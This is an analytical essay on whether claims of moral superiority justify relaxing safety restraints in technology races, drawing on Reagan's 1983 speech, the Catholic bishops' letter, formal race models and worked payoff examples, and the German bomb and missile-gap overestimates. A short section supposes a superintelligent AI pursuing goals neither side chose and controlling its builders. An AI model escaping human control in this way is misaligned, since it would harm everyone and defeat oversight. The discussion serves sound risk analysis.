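# Moral-Superiority Arguments in Technology Races and Their Effect on Safety Restraint

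## What the argument says and how its effects can be judged

A technology race is a contest in which states or companies try to reach some capability before their rivals do. Participants often use moral-superiority framing, the claim that their side should win because its values are better than the rival's. This claim becomes relevant to safety whenever someone proposes a safety restraint, which is any rule, delay, test, limit or renunciation that a side accepts to reduce harm from a technology. Supporters of racing have used the claim to argue that the better side must not slow down, while their opponents have often appealed to the same values to argue that it should.

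### Two texts from 1983

In the early 1980s a large American movement called for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan opposed it, and argued against it in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida, on 8 March 1983. Most of the *"Evil Empire" Speech* (1983) concerns school prayer, abortion and the place of religion in public life. Near the end, Reagan cited Lenin's view that morality is subordinate to class war and called the Soviet leaders "the focus of evil in the modern world". He asked the clergy not to treat the arms race as "a giant misunderstanding" and not to ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire".

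Reagan also made arguments against a freeze that did not depend on religion. He said it would reward the Soviet military build-up, leave ageing American forces vulnerable and remove Moscow's reason to bargain at the arms talks in Geneva. He also said a freeze would be "virtually impossible to verify", meaning that each side would have almost no way to check that the other was keeping its promise. People tend to forget that Reagan also used the speech to offer a 50 per cent cut in strategic ballistic missiles and the elimination of land-based intermediate-range missiles.

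Eight weeks later the American Catholic bishops adopted a pastoral letter on war and peace, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference's summary of the letter (1983). The bishops also argued from religious values but drew nearly the opposite lesson from them. They wanted the two superpowers to reach an immediate, verifiable agreement to stop testing, building and deploying new kinds of nuclear weapons, though they declined to tie this to any particular political initiative. They wrote that good ends such as protecting freedom cannot justify weapons that kill indiscriminately.

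Reagan had called the Soviet Union evil, but on 8 December 1987 he signed a major restraint with it, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, alongside the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles and, according to *Milestones*, the State Department's history of American diplomacy, provided for extensive verification for the first time, including intrusive inspections. A 1988 White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) credited the president's firmness and a proposal he had first made in 1981. But the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks, found that the boldest proposals in 1987 had come mostly from the Soviet side.

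### The premises

Written out as steps, the case for loosening a safeguard runs like this:

1. The rival will build the technology.
2. The rival's values are worse.
3. Whoever is first gains lasting power.
4. The safeguard costs time.
5. Therefore, relax the safeguard.

The claim about values is the only moral part of the argument. The rest still works if that claim is replaced with the observation that a rival with that much power could do one's own side great harm, whatever the rival's values. This version is the security argument, and a Soviet planner in 1983 could have used it against the United States.

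In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) draw the same distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They separate the view that a nation should race in its own interest from the view that it morally ought to. To support the first view, it is enough to show that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. Supporting the second requires showing that one side's victory would be much better for the world as a whole, for instance because liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such an advantage.

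Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the self-interested reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the other side does. The two authors think this misdescribes the real situation, since one side can influence whether the other races, but it does capture how advocates of racing reason. Because the scores are the same for both sides, this reasoning doesn't depend on which side is more decent.

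According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), the case that politicians and AI companies make for lighter regulation assumes that a burst of speed yields a durable lead, that safeguards slow development enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. None of these premises appeals to values, but the speeches and company submissions that the paper quotes are full of such appeals. OpenAI, for example, wanted American-led AI to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party. This moral language may be decoration, or it may affect the argument in ways that a list of strategic premises does not show.

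People use the moral claim partly to show how bad losing would be, but also to predict how a rival will behave. When Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, Washington did not see it as a threat, because nobody there expected Britain to use it on Americans. Reagan's appeal to Lenin also implied a prediction, since leaders who consider anything that serves the revolution moral will presumably cheat on a treaty. Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued in a 1949 memorandum that a government of atheists would not give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. Used this way, the moral claim supports the argument's factual claims and can be checked against what the rival did, such as whether it built the weapon or cheated on the treaty.

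The factual premises can also be false even if the Chinese government's values are much worse than the American government's. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, dispute the idea of lasting power, arguing that AI know-how leaks so fast through publication, copying and the poaching of researchers that leads do not last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing, since in their view it does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first.

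The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion. Relaxing a safeguard adds danger, so the conclusion follows only if the rival's victory would be worse than that added danger. How much worse it must be has to be calculated. In Orlando, Reagan spoke approvingly of a young father who would rather see his little girls die believing in God than grow up under communism and lose their faith. Anyone who ranks outcomes that way will accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

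### Restraint as one of the values

The bishops used their values to rule out certain actions. Catholic teaching, they wrote, requires a resolve not to intend or do moral evil "even to save our own lives". On that view, a safeguard against mass killing is part of what the better side is defending, so giving it up to win would be a kind of defeat. But the bishops did not ask the United States to disarm alone. They accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions, as a step toward disarmament, and they wanted a reciprocal halt, which would hold only while the rival also kept to it.

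Other appeals of this kind lead to unilateral restraint, which one side adopts without waiting for its rival. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999), a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, describes some reasoning in which officials reject an act because of "who we are". General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea, later called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or for national survival. If officials refuse for that reason, the rival's conduct has little bearing on their decision, just as a country that forbids torture does not lift the ban when it learns that its enemy tortures.

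A more political version holds that the race damages what it is meant to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) grants that defending liberal democracy ought to be a core American priority, but argues that a superintelligence built in a race would emerge from an unaccountable process, with too little time and openness for political oversight. It contends that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive the resulting concentration of power even if the United States won. This challenges the values premise itself, because the winner may no longer have the values it started with. The argument is still a forecast, since no such race has ended yet.

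### Telling whether the words changed a decision

Politicians often give moral reasons for things they would have done anyway. Private records can help identify their motives, because officials have less to gain from moral language when writing to one another. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to ask whether the historical comparisons that American leaders drew before intervening in Vietnam shaped the decision or only justified it. Khong concluded that leaders used the comparisons to reason about the decision as well as to justify it. Few private records are available yet for AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials, every one of which "came back to China". The officials were blunter there than in public and reportedly talked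 about being beaten, which is evidence, though second-hand, that the security argument was a real motive.

Whether a speaker believes the argument is a separate question from whether it affects decisions. Time reports that Reagan rewrote several parts of the Orlando speech by hand. A draft had said that historians would surely see the Soviets as the focus of evil; Reagan removed the reference to historians and made the charge directly. That is decent evidence of his conviction, but not that his conviction affected any decision about missiles. Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, advise scholars to set aside unanswerable questions about motive and study what people say, where, and to whom. An argument that its speaker does not believe can still change a decision if it leaves opponents without a reply their audience will accept.

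It therefore matters that the bishops, who opposed the argument, conceded a great deal. They wrote that Americans "need have no illusions about the Soviet system of repression" and that the facts did not support treating the two ways of life as equivalent. They even allowed that some regimes understand morality so differently that negotiations start from different premises. They considered this "no reason for not negotiating", though a very good reason for not doing it naively. Some of the dangers of the rivalry, they added, would exist between any two great powers, "even relatively benign ones". The bishops accepted the premise about values but denied that it settled the question, which suggests that the real quarrel over the freeze was about verification and the military balance.

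Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. The Orlando speech cannot have led to Reagan's offer on intermediate-range missiles, which he made in 1981, or prompted the bishops' letter, which they had been working on since that year. Reagan may have aimed the speech at Congress. In *Winning the Cold War*, an essay sympathetic to Reagan, Zakheim links its date and audience to a vote due in May 1983 on the MX, a large new missile that Congress had refused to fund in late 1982. The Center for History and New Media agrees that Reagan meant to turn clergy away from the freeze, but adds that nobody planned the address as a major one. The House of Representatives still passed a freeze resolution on 4 May, and Congress released money for the MX later that month, so anyone who credits the speech with the missile vote also has to explain the freeze vote.

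A stronger test is to compare cases where there was no rival, or no fear of one. Tannenwald chose four wars in which the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam, and in the Persian Gulf in 1991. Fear of retaliation therefore can't explain why American leaders held back from using nuclear weapons in the last three. If material interest explained everything, the records should show officials weighing only such things as stockpiles, targets and escalation, but if a moral norm mattered, they should also show people calling the use of nuclear weapons wrong or treating other people's horror as a reason against it.

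In the Korean War, the United States had both practical and political or moral reasons not to use the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile was too small and good targets too few. A State Department officer warned in November 1950 that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Tannenwald concludes that political and moral factors "may have been critical", but does not claim that the norm against using nuclear weapons was the only reason they weren't used. That caution seems right, especially since Ridgway's remark comes from a book published in 1967, years after the war. The same test applies to technology races. If a safeguard is dropped just as easily to meet a budget deadline when there is no enemy, the enemy's values are not the reason it was dropped.

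The INF Treaty is a rougher comparison, with the rival still present and the same president in office. By May 1988, in Moscow, Reagan was saying that the "evil empire" belonged to another time, so a softer view of the Soviet leaders may have helped the treaty. But Reagan had offered to eliminate the missiles in the same speech that used the phrase, so his harsh judgment did not prevent him from making an offer, at least on American terms.

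Other motives, most obviously money, push decisions in the same direction as moral-superiority arguments, and people who have these motives tend to use the same moral language. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critic who observes that many prominent promoters of the AI race story stand to gain from it through investments and permissive regulation. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety. Careers matter too, since an engineer who has spent ten years on a missile programme will find reasons to finish it. Bureaucratic rivalry has a similar effect, as when the US Air Force and Navy competed for nuclear missions and the budgets that came with them. These motives don't make the moral claim false, but they do mean that the most informative testimony comes from people who argued against their own interest.

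A real military threat is the hardest of these factors to separate out, because it is what the security argument describes. The bishops wrote that Soviet might left those living in its shadow "profoundly insecure", whether Moscow's aims were defensive or aggressive. Tannenwald adds the difficulty that supposedly material factors may themselves be products of a norm. Public opposition to the bomb was a political problem for Truman, but people opposed it partly because they thought it was wrong.

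### The three races in outline

The nuclear and space races were between the same two states and overlapped in time. Biology is a looser case, because it began as a contest over weapons and later also became one among scientists and companies.

| Race | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan |
| | 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
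| | 1950 | President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead |
| | 1954 | Fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll reaches Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew |
| | 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspend testing; Moscow resumes in September 1961 |
| | 1963 | The three powers ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| | 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty, which lapses in 2019 after the United States withdraws |
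| Space | 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| | 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth; President Kennedy sets the goal of a Moon landing within the decade |
| | 1967 | A fire on the ground kills the three Apollo 1 astronauts; Vladimir Komarov dies when Soyuz 1 crashes on its return |
| | 1969 | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon |
| Biology | 1969 | President Nixon renounces biological weapons |
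| | 1972 | States sign the Biological Weapons Convention; the Soviet Union goes on to expand a secret programme |
| | 1975 | Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced from different organisms |
| | 1979 | Anthrax escapes from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and kills dozens of people |
| | 1992 | President Yeltsin of Russia admits that the Soviet programme existed |
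| | 2015 | Chinese researchers report the first editing of genes in human embryos |
| | 2018 | The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announces the birth of gene-edited twins |

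## When a worse rival would justify taking more risk

Whether a rival's bad values justify relaxing a safeguard depends on how much danger the change adds, how much it improves the chance of winning, and how much worse the rival's success would be than one's own. Formal race models combine these quantities in one calculation. Reducing a rival's values to a single number is crude, but it lets one calculate how bad the rival has to be to justify racing.

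### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model also fits other technologies that greatly reward whoever comes first. It runs like this:

1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
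3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.
5. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that, like the father Reagan praised in Orlando, prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

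The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all have chosen safety s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the lower safety only adds danger of ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the teams settle there, or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1.

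With μ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The pattern in these percentages is informative, although they aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the right μ for a real race. Lower enmity makes the race safer in every column. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but not always when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. At enmity 0.5 and μ of 4, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two. Only weak teams take chances in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

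Surprisingly, the race in the paper's model is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to gamble. When all teams know these capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a narrow lead over a hated rival takes almost no precautions.

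Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the original model, in which the highest score always wins. In their version, a higher score only makes winning more likely, by an amount they call decisiveness. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead largely decides the winner, because cutting corners then adds more to the chance of winning. They give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing major results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on speed. Luck also changes the result on information. Knowing a rival's capability now makes the race safer than knowing only one's own, unless the race is highly decisive.

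Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may shift so much power that losing would endanger the loser. They doubt that even bitter rivals would sacrifice much safety to build a slightly better fighter jet. Both reasons raise the same enmity value, so a government could reach 0.9 through moral-superiority framing or through the security argument alone, and the model would predict the same cuts to safety. Moral-superiority framing changes that prediction only if it raises enmity above the level already produced by fear of the rival's power.

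People may not need a moral reason to take more risk in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs, with no clash of values between them. Each round, they chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more. Players chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. But these findings came from exploratory analysis after the study's preregistered hypotheses had failed, and only the player who chose the unsafe step risked a setback, so the study is modest evidence about races in which a disaster would harm everyone.

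### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Two sides each choose care or haste. A careful winner avoids disaster with probability 0.9, a hasty one with 0.7. If both make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, while a side that alone cuts safety wins with probability 0.7. One's own safe success is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and the rival's safe success is worth v, which is 1 − enmity. One's own side can then expect:

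| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side is careful** | 0.45 + 0.45v | 0.27 + 0.49v |
| **Own side is hasty** | 0.49 + 0.27v | 0.35 + 0.35v |

In the bottom left entry, for example, the chance of winning safely is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that the careful rival wins safely is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A safe win by the rival is valued at v, so the entry is 0.49 + 0.27v.

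Against a careful rival, haste is the better choice if 0.49 + 0.27v is more than 0.45 + 0.45v, so v must be below 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. Against a hasty rival, haste is the better choice if 0.35 + 0.35v is more than 0.27 + 0.49v, so v must be below 0.08/0.14, or about 0.57. This condition is easier to meet against a hasty rival because precautions only help a side that wins, and a careful side facing a hasty rival wins just 30 per cent of the time.

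If v is below 0.22, each side cuts safety whatever the other does. Each then expects 0.35(1 + v), although both would have expected 0.45(1 + v) if they had stayed careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 per cent without improving either side's chance of winning. If v is between 0.22 and 0.57, each side does best by copying the other, so it is stable for both to stay careful or for both to cut safety. Above 0.57, each side does better by staying careful whatever the other does.

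The result depends heavily on how much haste improves a side's chance of winning. If a side that alone cuts safety wins with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, haste is never the better choice, even when v is 0. Against a careful rival, haste yields 0.42 versus 0.45 for care, and against a hasty rival, it yields 0.35 versus 0.36. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models an agreement to hold back on AI, links this probability to verification. If the other side detects cheating quickly, the first to cheat may win only slightly more than half the time.

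### What later models find

Several recent models also produce a middle zone in which restraint is stable if each side trusts the other. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for this reason. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is larger.

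*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the paper's formulas, when equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A state would pause while its rival kept racing only if the harm reached about 8.9 times that value. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead in the model, it can also pause while the other races to overtake it.

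*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If that danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and if it is high, only holding back is. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds.

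Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that a bigger catastrophe does not deter racing at all. Tan models a race already under way, in which the other side will deploy its system anyway, so the expected harm from disaster is the same whether one races or holds back. In the worked illustration, haste against a careful rival raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 24 per cent, but haste against a hasty rival raises it only from 24 to 30. Tan assumes that one's own haste adds no danger at all in the second case, which leaves nothing to weigh against the hope of winning. This assumption seems too strong for states that can still slow or influence each other, but it explains why restraint is much easier to agree on before a race than during one. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize with the loser, which in the illustration means raising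 v.

### Testing the assumptions

The simplest models assume that one side wins and only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides spend less on safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. A short-lived lead has the opposite effect. A rival's victory that lasts six months is less terrible than a permanent one, so v rises.

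The models also tend to assume that somebody will win. A 2026 forum essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, considers restraint that means nobody builds superintelligence. If one side stops, the other can stop too, which is worth 0, or build alone, which brings either victory or doom. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, building alone is worse than stopping whenever the chance of doom exceeds 10 per cent. The harm of losing doesn't affect this choice, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. It matters again if the rival might cheat, and the worse the rival's victory would be, the more confidence one needs that it has really stopped.

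When disaster is set at 0, the value v of the rival's success depends partly on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose a government values its own success at 1, the rival's at 0 and human extinction at −10. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for its own success, the rival's success sits at 10/11, or about 0.91. That is far above both thresholds, so this government should stay careful even though it sees no value in the rival's victory. v falls below 0.22 only if a government regards life under the rival as nearly as bad as the disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

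Neither side knows the other's values exactly. Each has to guess how its rival ranks the outcomes, partly from speeches, and it may guess badly. In the middle zone, the better choice can depend on these guesses. At v = 0.5, a side does better to be careful if it thinks the rival is at least 17 per cent likely to be careful, but at v = 0.3 that threshold rises to 73 per cent. A leader who publicly equates the rival's victory with disaster gives the rival a reason to expect haste, and therefore to be hasty itself. Such a speech could make both sides less safe even if the leader does not mean it.

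Finally, safety measures may barely slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, whose author wants the United States to win, estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, with perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of proposals. Together, these would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Some safety rules might protect the lead, since securing a data centre against a rogue AI also keeps out Chinese spies. These figures are rough, and they do not cover a unilateral pause, which would shrink the lead far more. But when a safeguard barely slows development, dropping it adds danger without much improving the odds of winning, however bad the rival is.

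### Bad values and careless practice

People who say a rival is worse may mean that it would do terrible things with the technology, or that it is likely to cause an accident while building it. These faults don't always go together, since a cruel government can run a careful laboratory and an ally can be careless. In the illustration, v measures the harm from bad values, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.7 reflects careless practice.

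Most of the pressure from a hasty rival comes from its speed. If the rival is sloppy, with a safety of 0.7, but no faster, a careful opponent still wins half the time. Haste is then worthwhile only if v is below about 0.29, compared with 0.22 for a careful rival and 0.57 for one whose carelessness makes it faster. If a sloppy rival shares one's values completely, one still has good reason to hope to win, because one's own project is safer. That safety is one's only advantage, and copying the rival's methods would give it up, so there is no reason to copy them.

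The remedies differ too. A careless rival might accept help with safety techniques, which would make its victory less dangerous, while a rival with cruel aims might use the same help to achieve them. Anyone who worries about both carelessness and cruelty has to count them separately. Otherwise they count the rival's accidents twice, once as a chance of disaster and again as evidence of its wickedness.

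A rival's values may be linked to its safety practices. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may worry less about disasters than democracies do, citing research that found democracies take more care to reduce casualties in war. In their model, a democracy facing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. However, the model assumes this difference between regimes and does not show that any particular autocracy runs a more dangerous programme.

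### When racing is right

The argument sometimes succeeds. In the illustration, if v is 0 and the rival is careful, a side should cut safety even if that raises the chance of disaster after it wins from 10 to 35 per cent, because a 0.7 chance of winning times a 0.65 chance of avoiding disaster is still more than the 0.45 it would get by not cutting. Someone who believes that the rival would impose a permanent tyranny, hardly better than extinction, can rationally accept a good deal of danger.

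A worse rival justifies taking more risk only if haste greatly improves the odds of winning and the added danger is small enough to leave a net gain. Agreement must also be unattainable, since even two sides that detest each other do better when both are careful than when both rush. A government that believes its rival is terrible therefore has strong reasons to look for a way to verify an agreement before it races.

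The wartime atomic bomb project probably came closest to meeting these conditions. The United States feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and it could not realistically ask an enemy at war to admit inspectors. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be very unlikely, but some unease lasted until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that Washington would have taken fewer risks if its rival had been Britain. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, when the original justification no longer applied.

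### An AI that nobody controls

The argument from values depends on the winner deciding what the technology does. A bomb has no aims of its own, but a superintelligent AI might pursue goals that neither side chose, and then it would hardly matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state hoping to rule through such a system might end up under its control.

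In the original model, winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the chance that the winner keeps control and e is enmity. If s is 0.9, even a moderate dislike of the rival makes winning valuable. If s is 0.1, winning is worth at most 0.1, even to a side with the maximum enmity of 1. The argument from values therefore gets weaker as the danger grows. Careful practice becomes more important, because a careful winner may keep control where a careless one would not.

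Supporters of racing make the serious reply that a lead gives a country time for safety work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead the United States could "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe. A country level with its rival does not have that option. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises with its lead, which supports this argument. Fudenberg and Koh also describe equilibria in which the leading firm stops and waits for safety research to catch up.

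The same formula poses a problem for the argument that a government should seek a lead because its rival is evil. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.75 at enmity 0.4 but only 0.3 at enmity 1. The more a government fears the rival's victory, the less of its lead it will be willing to give up for safety. If it gained the lead by dropping safeguards, it also has to be able to restore them in time.

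Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It depends on China not starting a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and on Washington then being able to pressure Beijing into a safety regime or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to choose to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

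## How condemning a rival distorts estimates of it

A government that considers its rival wicked may also expect the rival to be faster or more reckless than it is. In the worked illustration, suppose the government values the rival's safe success at 0.4. If the rival is careful, the government does better by being careful too, with an expected value of 0.63 compared with 0.60 for haste. But if it wrongly believes the rival is hasty, it expects 0.49 from haste and 0.47 from care, so it cuts safety and raises the actual chance of disaster from 10 to 24 per cent. This can happen even if the government is right about the rival's values.

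The United States overestimated a hated rival at least twice, first with Germany's wartime atomic research and then with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. In both cases officials judged the rival harshly and had poor evidence about it, so determining which of these factors caused the overestimate takes some care.

### The German bomb

Between 1939 and 1942 it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had first-rate physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. According to the Nuclear Museum, European physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter informing President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. HistoryNet recounts that the Allies also knew German uranium research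 had started two years before the American effort. Later, after commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, the Allies saw the Germans quickly rebuild it.

These signs would have been alarming in any enemy country with the same physicists and factories. Nazi cruelty made the prospect of a German victory far worse, but it wasn't the reason people thought a German bomb was possible.

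The Nuclear Museum explains in *The Race for the Bomb* that by the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, and that they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. The Allies took about two years to find this out. Preston (2017) argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them to spy on the German work, obstruct it and try to finish a bomb first.

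General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had placed several leading scientists at the university, and found many of their papers. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that the Germans did not have an atomic bomb and probably would not get one soon.

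Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, had strong reason to hate the Nazis, since his parents died in a German concentration camp, according to The New York Review of Books. He still read the evidence correctly, but he later convinced himself, mistakenly, that Heisenberg and his colleagues had not understood how an atomic bomb would work. If hatred affected his judgment, it led him to underestimate the Germans' abilities rather than overestimate them.

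The finding had very little effect on the Manhattan Project. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that this betrayed an ally. He stayed on unhappily because the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he is quoted explaining in the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

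Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail, according to Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*. Colleagues most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how their work was used. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so few colleagues could have learned from his example. Rotblat was writing some forty years later, after a long campaign against nuclear weapons, and the scientists who stayed might have described their own motives more kindly.

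None of these reasons for staying depended on overestimating Germany. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. By the time the Allies corrected their estimate, the project had gained other purposes and momentum. The German case is therefore weak evidence that condemnation distorts estimates, though it shows that a corrected estimate may come too late to restore restraint.

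### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that it was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. If the Soviets had built several hundred of them by 1961, they might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over this "missile gap" before winning the presidency in 1960.

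The forecasts below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review written in 1968; the agency's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the September *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), the joint judgment of the intelligence agencies. Fred Kaplan and John Prados gave the final count at the JFK Library's panel of historians, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

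| Source of the figure | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Air Force view, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 200 |
| CIA view, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 |
| Army and Navy view, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
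| Historians' later count | 1961 | 4 |

The large drop in 1961 followed photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, which covered areas that American spy planes had missed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

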